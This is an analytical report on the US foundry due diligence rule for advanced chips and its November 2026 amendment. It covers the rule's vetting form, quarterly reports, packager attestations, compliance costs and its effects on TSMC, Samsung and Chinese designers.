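Under the November 2026 rule, according to 이, a foundry can no longer use paragraph b or c if the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Only paragraph a remains for chips from these designers. Morrison Foerster writes only that the "affected routes" depend on the location of the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters, so it is possible that some designers lost only one of the two paragraphs. The table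 below follows the ETNews account because it names both paragraphs and the country groups.

| Designer with no status | What rules out the transistor count | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in Shanghai | Location | A license |
| Company in Taiwan with a Chinese ultimate parent | Parent | A license |
| Independent company in Singapore or Malaysia | Location | Approved status or a license |
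| Singaporean subsidiary of a German company | Location | Approved status or a license, and possibly authorized status if the parent counts as the designer |
| German subsidiary of a Singaporean company | Parent | Authorized status, approved status or a license |
| Independent German company | Nothing | The count, authorized status, approved status or a license |

Chinese designers can't get approved or authorized status, so their only option is a license. Singaporean and Malaysian designers can apply for approval, but unlike German designers, they have no authorized status to use while they wait for a decision.

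The location test spares foundries the difficult work of investigating who owns a customer. Suppose a Malaysian start-up orders a chip with 28 billion transistors. Under the original text, the foundry could accept an approved packager's transistor count without learning who owned the start-up, unless there were red flags. Now the foundry can't accept that count, because of the start-up's location alone. A front company therefore gains nothing by hiding a Chinese owner, but an honest Malaysian start-up can't use the packager's count either.

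In its summary of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change as giving the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production in third countries. Under the original rule, BIS received information about approved and authorized designers, but a chip that qualified on its transistor count required neither a report nor a license, so BIS might never learn of the order. When a license is required, BIS learns of the order from the application, before the chips ship.

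The change reaches well beyond its stated target, front companies with split designs. It covers ordinary phone chips whose designs nobody has split, and designers in D:4 countries such as Saudi Arabia.

The approved packager list has lost much of its value as a result. Before the change, an attestation from ASE or Amkor could help a designer anywhere. It now helps only designers outside the affected countries, and most of them can become authorized anyway. The change is particularly odd for KESM, Fabrinet and HT Micron, which are based in three of the five countries that BIS considers risky. For example, BIS still accepts HT Micron's attestation for a German designer's chip, but not for a chip from a designer in Brazil, where HT Micron is based.

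The list may matter more again after December 31, when designers that have not applied for approval are due to lose authorized status.

### One order before and after

For example, a company designs a network equipment processor with 20 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. The processor's actual performance is far below the limits in 3A090.a. A foundry in Taiwan makes the dies, an approved packager in Taiwan packages them, and the finished chips go to the designer in its home country. The designer has neither approved nor authorized status and is not on the Entity List.

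| Step | Before November 19, 2026, either designer | Since then, Singaporean designer | Since then, Chinese designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The packager attests to 20 billion transistors | The presumption is overcome | The presumption stands | The presumption stands |
| Foundry ships dies to the packager in Taiwan | No license | Apparently no license, because Taiwan is not on the list of destinations | License required, because the dies are for a Chinese company |
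| Packager ships finished chips to the designer | No license | License required | License required |

The chip and its transistor count are the same in every column. For the Singaporean designer, the license requirement first arises when the packager ships the finished chips, so the foundry could make dies that the packager cannot deliver. Foundries will probably want to see a license before they start production. For the Chinese designer, the requirement arises earlier, when the dies leave the foundry.

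The second row depends on the destination list. *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo, instead describes a license requirement for exports to *any* country when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. If that were right, delivering the Singaporean designer's chips to Japan, for example, would still require a license. But this reading is doubtful because BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement in the same rule. The description fits the January 2025 text better.

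### The reaction in Korea and Taiwan

Korean newspapers treated the amendment as a threat to Korea's chip industry as well as to Chinese customers. 이 calls the packager's attestation a "fast track" for orders from designers in third countries and reports fears that losing it will harm Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers.

Samsung seems to have the most to lose. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that names Kunlun, the AI chip unit of search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as two of Samsung's Chinese customers. Some Chinese companies had received chips without a license after independent packaging and testing companies confirmed the products were not controlled, which is how paragraph c was meant to work. Samsung has not stopped all shipments to the two customers, and the volume affected is unconfirmed.

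The other Korean companies on the list are probably less exposed. LB Semicon and Steco, for example, do much of their work on display driver chips, which mostly use older, planar transistors. Those chips are outside the presumption and never needed an attestation. Doosan Tesna could suffer indirectly, because it tests processors that Samsung makes and would have less work if Samsung's foundry lost orders.

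The Straits Times reports that TSMC's Chinese customers will mostly have to use 28 and 40 nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Those processes are planar and outside the presumption, but a chip made with them needs far more silicon and power for the same work. Designers also have to redesign an existing chip to move it to an older process, and a modern phone processor made that way would not be competitive.

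Faisal cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC has also paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it reviews compliance. This would be consistent with a rule that covers Singaporean and Malaysian designers, though the report does not name the companies.

An industry source quoted by the Financial Times, and relayed by 박, expects the US government to approve exports of phone chips but warns that the wait could seriously disrupt production. Formally, however, a presumption of denial applies to Chinese companies. The source may be right that BIS has little reason to refuse an ordinary phone processor, but BIS has not committed to approving such exports. Companies can request changes to the November rule by submitting comments to BIS until January 19, 2027.

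## What foundries and packagers must collect, report and keep

Even when an attestation overcomes the presumption, a foundry must look into its customer. If the designer is authorized rather than approved, the foundry must also send BIS a vetting form and sales figures every quarter. WilmerHale notes that these duties add to the due diligence the EAR already required. Packagers have fewer of these duties.

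### The steps for a new order

BIS does not prescribe a sequence, but a foundry with a new customer would sensibly work in this one.

1. **Classify the order.** If the chip is not an advanced-node logic chip, the presumption does not apply and only the ordinary export rules remain.
2. **Check the designer's status.** The foundry looks for the designer in supplement no. 6. If the name is missing, the foundry asks where the designer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters and whether the designer will supply the information for BIS. After December 31, 2026, it also needs the date of the designer's application for approved status.
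3. **Obtain the attestation.** This is a datasheet from an approved or authorized designer or, where the November 2026 rule still allows it, a transistor count.
4. **Screen the customer** and the other parties to the order.
5. **Ship or apply for a license.** If the presumption stands, the foundry follows the license rules for a 3A090.a chip.
6. **Report** the sale, if the designer is authorized.
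7. **Keep the records.**

The first four steps belong before production, because a foundry that finds a problem later is left with wafers that no other customer wants.

### The vetting form

For authorized designers, foundries must complete the form in supplement no. 2 to part 743 of the EAR. It has 21 yes-or-no questions, all worded so that "yes" indicates a possible concern. The foundry writes next to each "yes" how it resolved the concern.

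The first seven questions test whether the company is genuine. The foundry checks whether the company has a website, uses its own domain for email, and has a valid physical address. It then compares that address with the country code of the company's phone number and the region of its website's IP address. It also checks whether a supposedly civilian company shares its address with a military facility, and whether public records contradict the company's description of itself, as when a "large enterprise" has only a few employees. These checks take little effort, but some will often flag a legitimate company. For example, a start-up in Taiwan that rents space on an American web server would fail the IP address check.

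The next three questions concern the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other US government lists of restricted parties. The foundry checks the designer's name and address against the list, then checks whether the designer's senior managers or technical leaders "overlap" with a listed entity. The overlap question takes the most work because the foundry has to find out who the leading engineers are and where else they work. BIS does not explain whether a former job counts. It gives process engineers who run development or production as its example of technical leaders, which suits a chip factory better than a design company.

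For three more questions, the foundry must find out whether any parent, subsidiary or ultimate beneficial owner has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, whether any of these companies matches the screening list, and whether any other party to the transaction is in Macau or a D:5 country. A sales subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai calls for an explanation, but an ultimate parent headquartered there disqualifies the designer from authorized status, whatever the explanation.

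The last eight questions are about the transaction itself. Warning signs include

- a stated end use that does not fit the customer's business,
- a quantity that does not fit its size,
- a price above the market,
- a refusal to answer questions about end users and end uses, and
- payments from companies in third countries that have no other part in the deal.

Two of the eight questions concern freight forwarders, which arrange transport for other companies. One is whether a forwarder is the final destination, since a forwarder has no use for chips and the real recipient would remain unknown. The other is whether the deal involves several forwarders in third countries. The remaining question is whether invoices and similar documents list parties other than the designer. In this industry the answer will often be "yes", because foundries routinely send dies to packagers.

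The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in the preamble to the January 2025 rule that an unresolved "yes" is a red flag, which the foundry must investigate further before it proceeds. A foundry that cannot resolve a red flag should drop the order or take it to BIS. A resolved "yes" does not block the sale, though BIS will see the answer and the explanation.

The form is formally due only with the quarterly report, which may be four months after the sale. A foundry that waited that long could discover a red flag after shipping the chips, so in practice it has to complete the form before shipping. It should also answer the questions itself, because although the designer agrees to provide information, a front company is unlikely to disclose that it shares managers with a listed one.

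None of the 21 questions is about the chip's performance, memory or transistor count. BIS calls the form "not an exhaustive list" of due diligence requirements, so a foundry can still have reason to ask more even if all 21 answers raise no concerns.

### A new customer

Suppose a Dutch start-up orders a processor for industrial cameras from a foundry in Taiwan, for shipment in mid-December 2026. A Malaysian company will package the dies. The chip has too many transistors, 38 billion, to overcome the presumption by transistor count, but its datasheet lists a TPP of 900 and a low performance density. The start-up has no parent company and agrees to supply the information for BIS, so it is an authorized designer and can use its datasheet to overcome the presumption.

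Fourteen of the answers on the form are "no". The other seven need an explanation.

| Subject of the question | What the foundry finds | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Region of the website's IP address | The website runs on a server in the United States | The hosting contract |
| Public records | The company claims 60 employees, but the Dutch register shows nine | Payroll records for engineers at its Indian subsidiary |
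| Shared leadership | A Chinese company register names the chief technology officer as a director of a firm on the Entity List | Proof that the officer has resigned and the register is out of date |
| Related companies in D:5 countries | The start-up has a subsidiary in Shenzhen | Evidence that the subsidiary only provides customer support |
| Other parties on the documents | The invoice lists the Malaysian packager | The packaging contract |
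| Final destination | The finished chips go to a freight forwarder in Singapore | The name of the buyer, and the buyer's own confirmation |
| Payments from third countries | A fund in Singapore pays the deposit | The investment agreement, and information about who owns the fund |

The website, the packager and probably the employee count are easy to explain. The directorship is more serious. If the chief technology officer still holds it, no document from the start-up can remove the overlap, and the foundry should not ship without going to BIS. Whether the forwarder remains a concern depends on the start-up's answers. If the start-up identifies a camera factory in Germany and the factory confirms the order, the foundry can record that and proceed. If the start-up refuses to identify the buyer, the foundry has an eighth "yes", because the start-up has refused to answer questions about end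 users.

Section 743.9 does not require the foundry to tell BIS if it turns the order down. The reports cover chips that a foundry has made and sold. Unless the first foundry chooses to tell BIS about the refusal, the start-up could take the same design to another foundry without BIS knowing that the first had refused it.

### The quarterly reports

BIS placed the duty to report on foundries because only a few companies can make 3A090.a chips, while designers are numerous. The report for each authorized designer must contain

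- the designer's name, address and point of contact,
- the vetting form, and
- for each category of chip, the designer, the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity sold during the quarter.

The foundry's own name and address go at the top of every page of the report, which the foundry may send by email. BIS does not specify whether "quantity" means wafers, dies or finished chips. Since a foundry may sell whole wafers, it should state which unit it used.

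The rule is less clear about which chips belong in the report. Section 743.9 covers chips that are "specified" in 3A090.a and those "presumed" to be, but some of its paragraphs mention only chips "classified" there. A foundry might argue that the Dutch camera processor is not covered, because the datasheet has overcome the presumption. That would defeat the purpose of the reports. BIS accepts the word of designers it has not vetted in exchange for information about them, and most of their chips are ordinary ones that a datasheet clears. The section's heading also refers to foundries producing advanced-node logic chips in general. The safer reading is that Note 1 presumes every such chip to be a 3A090.a item, so the foundry reports it even if the presumption is later overcome.

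The preamble and the regulation give slightly different due dates.

| Period | Due under the regulation | Due under the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| First period, ending April 30, 2025 | May 31, 2025 | May 31, 2025 |
| May 1 to July 31 | August 30 | August 31 |
| August 1 to October 31 | November 30 | November 30 |
| November 1 to January 31 | March 2, or March 1 in a leap year | February 28 |
| February 1 to April 30 | May 30 | May 31 |

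The deadlines differ because the regulation allows 30 days after the end of each later period, while the preamble gives the last day of the following month. The regulation is binding, but a foundry can meet both deadlines by using the earlier date.

The regulation also gives January 15, 2025 as the start of the first period, while the preamble gives January 31. The later date is more plausible because it is the rule's compliance date.

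The report for the current period will cover sales made before and after the December 31 cutoff for authorized designers. If the Dutch start-up does not apply for approved status in time, it will stop being an authorized designer, but the foundry must still report the December shipment.

### Approved designers

Foundries do not have to file these reports or complete the form for approved designers. If an authorized designer joins the approved list, the foundry can omit later shipments to it from the reports. Section 743.9 contains no reporting duty for approved designers, and it prevails over the preamble, where BIS writes that foundries must conduct "continuous technical and KYC due diligence" (KYC stands for "know your customer") on approved designers too and report the results. BIS reserves the right to impose reporting requirements on approved designers and packagers that raise security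 concerns.

A foundry can accept an approved designer's datasheet as evidence of performance, but the datasheet doesn't cover the freight forwarder, the buyer or an unvetted packager. The foundry must still screen those parties and respond to red flags. It should also confirm that the order really comes from the listed company, because supplement no. 6 lists names without addresses, and a fraudulent customer could use a similar name.

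A foundry can also check whether the datasheet is plausible. If the datasheet lists a TPP of 1,000 for an 800-square-millimeter die that will sit beside high-bandwidth memory, the foundry should ask why, since Nvidia's H100 is about that size and far more powerful.

### What packagers must do

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* states that all three ways of overcoming the presumption require reporting to BIS. But Section 743.9 applies only to foundries, and only to their work for authorized designers. A packager gives its attestation to the foundry and files no report.

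| Duty | Foundry | Packager |
|---|---|---|
| Overcome the presumption before shipping, or follow the 3A090.a license rules | Yes | Yes |
| Attest to the transistor count | If it packages the chip itself | If it is an approved packager |
| Complete the vetting form | For authorized designers | No |
| File quarterly reports | For authorized designers | No |
| Screen the parties and resolve red flags | Yes | Yes |
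| Keep records | Yes | Yes |

A company's duties depend on its role in each order. If TSMC packages a die that GlobalFoundries made for an authorized designer, GlobalFoundries files the report. If each company made one of the dies in the package, both file.

### Records

The January 2025 rule amended part 762 of the EAR to require companies to keep the vetting form and everything relating to a request to join, change or leave the approved lists. Companies must usually keep these records for five years, generally counted from the export or the end of the transaction, whichever is later.

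Part 762 covers attestations even though BIS did not add them to the list, because it already requires companies to keep the correspondence, notes and contracts for transactions subject to the EAR. For a transistor count, a useful file would contain the density figure and its source, the die area, the figures for any other dies and a drawing of the package. Without these, a foundry or packager would find it hard to show years later that it had counted honestly.

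### Who is liable for a false attestation

The rule has no provision on false attestations, so the general rules in part 764 of the EAR apply. They prohibit false or misleading statements to BIS in connection with an export or a required report, including statements that reach BIS through someone else. A designer that gives a foundry a false datasheet, or a packager that knowingly understates a transistor count, can therefore violate the EAR without writing to BIS. Either may also be liable for causing the foundry's violation.

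BIS can also impose civil penalties on the foundry, even if the designer deceived it. If the chip is really a 3A090.a item and the shipment needed a license, the foundry has shipped without one, and BIS doesn't have to prove that the foundry knew. The attestation and a complete file would be good reasons for leniency. They would help much less if the foundry had left a "yes" on the form unresolved, because the EAR's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which BIS may infer from a company's willful avoidance of facts.

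A false count for a harmless chip is a harder case. Suppose an approved packager attests to 29 billion transistors when the correct figure is 31 billion, and the chip's TPP is only 400. Under Note 1, the "attestation" overcomes the presumption, and the note does not expressly require it to be true. The foundry could argue that it had the required document and that the chip was never a 3A090.a item. BIS could answer that a false attestation does not overcome the presumption, so the foundry had to treat the chip as restricted. BIS's reading better fits the rule's purpose, since otherwise a careless count would have the same effect as a careful one. But it would be harsh to penalize a foundry that reasonably relied on a packager BIS had approved.

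### What changed in 2026

The April 2026 rule only moved the cutoff for authorized designers and did not change the form or the reports. The form was still in the regulations on August 6, 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*.

In its summary of the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions no change to the form or the quarterly reports. But the rule amends parts 743 and 762, which contain the reporting and recordkeeping provisions, and part 732, which contains the red flags. Morrison Foerster notes that reporting is a condition of the exclusion for American-headquartered customers, which is likely one reason for the change to part 743. Foundries should check the amended parts before using the 2025 version of the form for shipments after November 19.

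A foundry must now identify a designer's ultimate parent before relying on a transistor count, even if the designer is German or Japanese.

The ownership check under the new data center control also goes further than the vetting form. It covers "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or D:5 countries, while the form covers only parents, subsidiaries and ultimate beneficial owners. If a Chinese investment fund held 15% of a Dutch designer of AI accelerators, the foundry could probably answer "no" on the form but would have to consider the stake under the November rule. A stake of that size would not by itself create a license requirement, but it would give the foundry a reason to ask whose data centers the accelerators are for.

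## What the rule costs companies and whom it favors

BIS estimated how much paperwork the rule would cause, but not the cost of delayed shipments, new packaging arrangements or lost orders. Those costs are probably much larger, and they fall mainly on designers and packagers without approved status.

### BIS's estimates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the original rule to add 375 license applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other additional submissions, some to BIS and some to other companies. The April 2026 extension of authorized status came with further estimates.

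| What BIS expected | Number | Hours in total | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications (2025 rule) | 375 | About 184, at BIS's standard rate | 29.4 minutes |
| Other submissions (2025 rule) | 1,704 | 385 | About 14 minutes |
| Advisory opinion requests (2026 extension) | 75 | 38 | About 30 minutes |
| Additional approved designers (2026 extension) | 20 | 385 | About 19 hours |

The two estimates for the 2025 rule add up to about 570 hours a year for all companies together, or a little over three months' work for one person. This is hard to believe, because a foundry could hardly complete the 21-question vetting form in the estimated 14 minutes, even for an ordinary customer. The later figures are no more convincing. In the 2026 extension, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives 385 hours for 20 approved designers, the same number it gave for 1,704 submissions a year earlier,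 so someone may have copied it.

The number of filings is more informative than the hours. Even if each of the 1,704 submissions were a quarterly report on a single designer, they would cover only 426 authorized designers. The estimate of 375 applications is also very low for a license requirement that covered every advanced-node logic chip in the world, so BIS expected nearly all orders to overcome the presumption. That estimate is now out of date for Chinese designers, who can no longer rely on a transistor count.

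BIS did not classify the rule as a "significant regulatory action", a category that calls for a fuller assessment of costs and benefits. The law requires an analysis of the effect on small businesses only for rules that an agency must first publish as proposals. Export control rules are exempt from that step, so BIS did not prepare one.

BIS called the burden of the quarterly reports "minimal", since only a few foundries have to file them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote for the Washington think tank, emphasizes how much work the rule creates for foundries. Both descriptions can be true. TSMC had revenue of about $90 billion in 2024 and can afford a larger compliance department. Its smaller customers may find it harder to supply what that department asks for.

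### Fifteen days to comply

BIS published the rule on January 16, 2025 and required compliance from January 31. An advanced wafer usually spends two to three months or more in the foundry, so many wafers started under the old rules and finished under the new ones. The grace period covered only shipments already on their way on January 31, so it did not help with these wafers. A designer whose packager was not on BIS's list had two weeks to find another, although preparing a new packager to handle a chip and testing the result for reliability commonly takes months.

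The comment period ran until March 14, six weeks after companies had to comply. BIS allowed even less time for its November 2026 rule. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection on November 16.

### The public comments

On March 15, 2025, the docket for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures* (2025) listed 15 comments. Some may have had little to do with foundries, because the bureau used the same docket for changes to a December 2024 rule on chipmaking equipment and related items. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on 2024 and 2025 Semiconductor Rules* (2025), for example, addresses both rules.

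The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members design, manufacture and package chips, represents more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip companies outside the US. It accepted that export controls are necessary but asked BIS to change the foundry rule in seven ways.

| Subject | The association's reason | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Small chips | Chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors are unlikely to be useful for training AI | An exemption, if necessary only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent, such as a die-to-die connection |
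| Shared prototype wafers | A few hundred dies per design are too few for AI, but every submission causes paperwork | An exemption, or acceptance of the foundry's own count, or at least freedom to use any packager for up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per user and production run |
| Foundries' test chips | They only check the foundry's own process, and they return to the foundry | An exemption |
| Timing of attestations | A packager cannot vouch for a finished package before it has the dies | Permission to ship to an approved packager without an attestation |
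| Dummy transistors | They do no computing | Their exclusion from the count |
| Subsidiaries | The US parent is responsible for due diligence, and foreign packagers would take over any lost business | Approved status for wholly owned subsidiaries wherever they are, or acceptance of the parent's attestation for plants in D:5 countries |
| Testing companies | Only the company that packages a chip can check its count | Approved lists limited to companies that design or package chips |

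The exemption for small chips would mainly have let designers without status use any packager they liked, because a chip with 9 billion transistors already passed under the original rule if the foundry or an approved packager packaged it. The exemption would have covered many chips for cars and wireless devices, but not the latest phone processors, which have about twice as many transistors. The condition about die-to-die connections is the best part of the proposal, because it would have denied the exemption to small dies that a customer could join into a large processor.

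The request about shared wafers matters most to start-ups and universities, which often cannot pay for a whole production run. Several customers put their designs on one wafer and split the cost, and the foundry ships each a small number of bare dies. If a designer has no status under the rule, its dies must go to an approved packager even when it only wants to test them in its own laboratory.

Nobody can change a die's transistor count once the foundry has finished it, so the association argued that the risk is low, but a customer could still put several dies in one package. The limit of 600 dies is the stronger safeguard. A die with just under 30 billion transistors could have a TPP of about 5,900 if it matched the performance per transistor of Nvidia's H100. Together, 600 of them would have a TPP of about 3.5 million, equal to some 220 H100s and well below the 12 million that BIS now treats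 as significant for a data center. However, the association proposed no limit on how many runs a customer could order in a year.

Foundries may be able to avoid the problem with test chips by counting as authorized designers themselves. TSMC arguably could, because it designs its own test chips and has its headquarters in Taiwan. It would then have to complete a vetting form about itself and send BIS quarterly reports on its own orders, so an exemption would be simpler.

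The proposal on timing is sensible, because the presumption applies again when the packager ships the finished chips. If the count proved too high, a company that BIS had vetted would be holding the dies. The proposal on subsidiaries is harder to accept. It would remove doubt about the status of American-owned packaging plants in China, but BIS wrote the rule partly because it feared that dies would be diverted after leaving the foundry.

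The association did not complain about the 15-day compliance period or about confidential design data, which is mainly a concern for designers that apply for approved status.

The association did not estimate what the rule would cost either. It warned that export controls in general lead customers to "design out" American technology, replacing it with products outside US jurisdiction, and asked the government to study whether past controls had achieved their aims.

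The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have adopted any of the seven proposals. Its correction of the license table took effect in February 2025, a month before the comment period closed, and the 2026 extension changed only a date. In the summary of its November 2026 rule, BIS mentions no exemption for small chips, prototypes or test chips.

The November rule solved part of the prototype problem by ending the worldwide license requirement. A foundry in Taiwan can now ship bare prototype dies to a German start-up in Germany without a license, but the rule gave no such relief to a start-up in Singapore.

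### What TSMC told its Chinese customers

In early February 2025, several outlets reported that TSMC had written to many Chinese chip designers about the rule. According to TechNode's *New US sanctions halt TSMC shipments to more mainland China chip design* (2025), TSMC would suspend shipments of products at 16/14 nanometers and below unless a company on BIS's list packaged them. Wang, in *TSMC tightens restrictions on Chinese IC firms*, adds that TSMC wanted a copy of the packager's certification before shipping.

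Both reports and TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025) rely on the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, so the three count as one source. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC bans more chip sales to China* gives a similar account based on Taiwan's United Daily News. The story is credible because TSMC was asking for what the rule required for a designer with no status.

According to TrendForce, several Chinese designers confirmed to ijiwei that they had to move affected chips to an approved packager, and designers without one faced severe delays. For some sensitive orders, designers reportedly had to hand over the whole process, from the final design file to testing, and could not intervene. CSIS cites reports that TSMC also stopped orders packaged in China by approved packagers. If so, TSMC was stricter than the rule's text, which does not say where an approved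 packager's plant must be.

These reports show that TSMC changed its terms and that some customers had to change packagers, but not how many orders stopped or for how long. In its 2024 annual report, published in early 2025 when the rule was only weeks or months old, TSMC said that the rule might delay or prohibit some shipments but that export controls had not materially affected its results so far.

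TSMC's revenue from customers based in China fell from $2.4 billion (about 9% of its total revenue) in the last quarter of 2024 to $1.8 billion (7%) in the first quarter of 2025, then rose to $2.7 billion (9%) in the second. The dip could reflect a disruption that ended once customers had found approved packagers, but the first quarter is usually weak for phone chips, and the figures include older processes that the rule does not cover.

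An earlier US measure also makes the effect hard to isolate. TrendForce notes that the US government reportedly asked TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping chips at 7 nanometers and below to Chinese customers for AI and graphics processors. Some Chinese AI companies had therefore lost access to these chips before BIS published the foundry rule. The rule's new license requirement did not apply to items that BIS had exempted from such individual instructions in the previous twelve months.

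Advanced production for Chinese designers continued under the rule in 2025. That May, Xiaomi introduced the XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3 nanometer process. It has 19 billion transistors, well below the 30 billion limit.

For Samsung, the reported pauses in shipments to Chinese customers date only from November 2026.

A foundry that stops shipments may also face claims from its customers. TSMC mentions a 2021 Chinese measure that lets Chinese companies sue a multinational for harm it causes them by complying with foreign law. TSMC has a factory in Nanjing, so it cannot simply ignore a Chinese judgment.

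### Did the work go to Chinese foundries?

DIGITIMES's *Chinese IC firms may shift 14nm orders to SMIC* raised the possibility, when TSMC began to enforce the rule, that Chinese firms would move orders to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has its own 14 nanometer process. There is little evidence that many orders moved in 2025.

Changing packagers was usually easier than changing foundries. A designer that moves from TSMC to SMIC has to adapt its chip to a different process, pay for new masks and test the chip again. A designer that changes only the packager can keep the same die. SMIC also had nothing comparable to TSMC's 3 nanometer process. Caixin reported that several Chinese AI chip companies were still using TSMC and Samsung until November 2026, which is further evidence against a large shift.

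Under the November rule, a new packager no longer helps a Chinese designer. For a chip at 14 nanometers, SMIC is now the obvious alternative to waiting for a license that BIS will presumably refuse. A designer that needs a more advanced process has a harder choice, since Chinese capacity is scarce and Huawei competes for it. It is too early to tell from orders or revenue what these companies have done.

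### Which designers benefit

An approved designer faces almost no burden under the rule because its ordinary chips need neither a listed packager nor a transistor count. An authorized designer has the same advantages for now but has to disclose more.

Vetting a customer costs a foundry about the same whether the order is large or small. The foundry has to answer the same 21 questions for a start-up that orders 20 wafers as for a company that orders 20,000, so vetting the start-up costs more per chip. This gives foundries a reason to prefer large customers or to charge small ones more, though it is unclear whether any foundry has done so.

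The list may also affect the business of designing chips for other companies. Broadcom and Marvell, which both do this work, are approved designers. Their Taiwanese competitors Alchip and Global Unichip are not on the original list and must apply by the end of 2026 to remain authorized. Until BIS explains whether the service company or its client counts as the designer, a client with no status of its own has some reason to choose Broadcom or Marvell.

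Qualcomm and MediaTek are the phone chip companies most likely to gain from the rule. Chinese phone makers are among their largest customers, and some of them have started designing their own processors. Since November 2026, a foundry needs a license to make such a processor for Xiaomi, but it can still make one for Qualcomm, which can sell it to Xiaomi. Xiaomi gets a chip of similar performance either way, so the rule affects who designs the chips in Chinese phones more than it limits the phones' computing power.

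Bitcoin mining is an even clearer example. Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, three companies of Chinese origin, make nearly all the world's mining machines. Their chips are small and simple, so they could easily meet the transistor limit until November 2026. Block, which began selling its own machines in 2025, is an approved designer and does not depend on that limit. It would benefit greatly if its competitors lost access to TSMC and Samsung, although BIS has given no sign that it regards mining chips as a threat.

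Designers in Israel, Singapore and other places outside the authorized category are at a disadvantage while they wait for BIS to decide on their applications for approved status. A delay of several months is harder on start-ups than on large companies, because a start-up can miss a product cycle or run out of money.

All of these are likely effects, inferred from the terms of the rule. There are no market share figures yet to confirm them, and in phones and mining the decisive change is only a few weeks old.

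### What packagers gain and lose

CSIS warns that a packager without approved status risks losing its business in chips at 16/14 nanometers and below, except where an approved or authorized designer can attest. An unlisted packager in Taiwan can apply for that status, but Chinese packagers such as JCET and Tongfu cannot.

The Chinese packager Tongfu can still package AMD's less powerful processors, but it cannot package a chip with similar performance that TSMC makes for a Chinese designer unless TSMC first gets a license. The rule thus deprived Chinese packagers of work on their Chinese customers' foreign-made chips but let them keep much of their work for American companies.

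Approved packagers outside China stood to gain packaging orders in 2025. ASE and Amkor were probably the best placed, since they had the capacity and experience to take on complex chips quickly. The gain may not last, though. A Chinese designer that moved its packaging from JCET to ASE in early 2025 paid for new tooling and tests, but by late 2026 the move no longer exempted it from the license requirement.

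The Semiconductor Industry Association feared that foreign packagers would take business from American ones if BIS did not extend approved status to subsidiaries. This could happen if BIS treats Amkor's subsidiaries differently from ASE's. If it treats them alike, both companies face the same uncertainty, and neither has an obvious advantage. An unlisted foreign packager could not take the work either.

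### The case for the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's main argument for the rule is that it gives foundries certainty. In its press release, the bureau described the rule as providing "additional safeguards and guidance for chip manufacturers". A foundry can now look for a name on a list or compare a number with a limit, instead of judging whether a customer's claims are believable. This helps foundries, especially those that face large penalties if they misjudge a customer.

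BIS has undermined that benefit with errors in the text and by leaving the status of the AI Diffusion Rule unresolved for 18 months. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained in a letter that the May 2025 announcement had created "ambiguity" about the foundry rule. The chairman considered it unclear whether a foundry such as TSMC could send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China without following the rule, and thought BIS should have confirmed that the rule remained in effect. The November 2026 amendment removed any doubt that the rule was still in effect, because it tightened the rule.

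The claim that most customers need no license has better support. North American companies provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and many of the largest, including Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, are approved designers. Most of the remaining revenue came from places where designers could be authorized. Because the rule barely affects such a large share of orders, it can tightly restrict the rest without doing much harm to TSMC, which is consistent with what the company told its shareholders.

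Another argument for the rule is that it makes competition fairer, because without a common standard, a foundry that questions its customers closely can lose orders to one that asks less. The rule requires TSMC, Samsung and Intel to obtain the same kinds of attestation, so a customer with a doubtful datasheet gains little by switching between them. US rules may formally cover chips that SMIC makes with American equipment, but in practice a Chinese designer that TSMC turns away can still ask SMIC to make its chip, and SMIC has strong commercial reasons to accept.

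## Enforcement and how well the rule can stop diversion

BIS does not appear to have penalized anyone for breaking the foundry rule in the 22 months since companies had to comply with it. This is weak evidence that companies have obeyed it, because export control cases take years. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty* (Morales, 2026) reports that the German company settled in June 2026 over sales of about $72 million to Huawei, some of which dated from 2020. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million for illegal shipments worth about $126 million. The fine was the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transaction. Both cases fall under other controls, but they show that BIS will punish large and otherwise reputable companies, the kind the foundry rule relies on.

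### The inquiry into TSMC

The most relevant open case is the Commerce Department's investigation of TSMC's work for Sophgo, the Chinese designer whose die was found in a Huawei AI processor. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (reprinted in Claims Journal, 2025). The figure came from two unnamed people, and it was unclear how or when the matter would end (Cao, 2025).

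The size of the possible fine is consistent with the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the wafers. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, has put that value at roughly $500 million, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, which would make the maximum about $1 billion. A fine of that size would be more than three times the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for shipping hard drives to Huawei, but only about 1% of TSMC's 2024 revenue.

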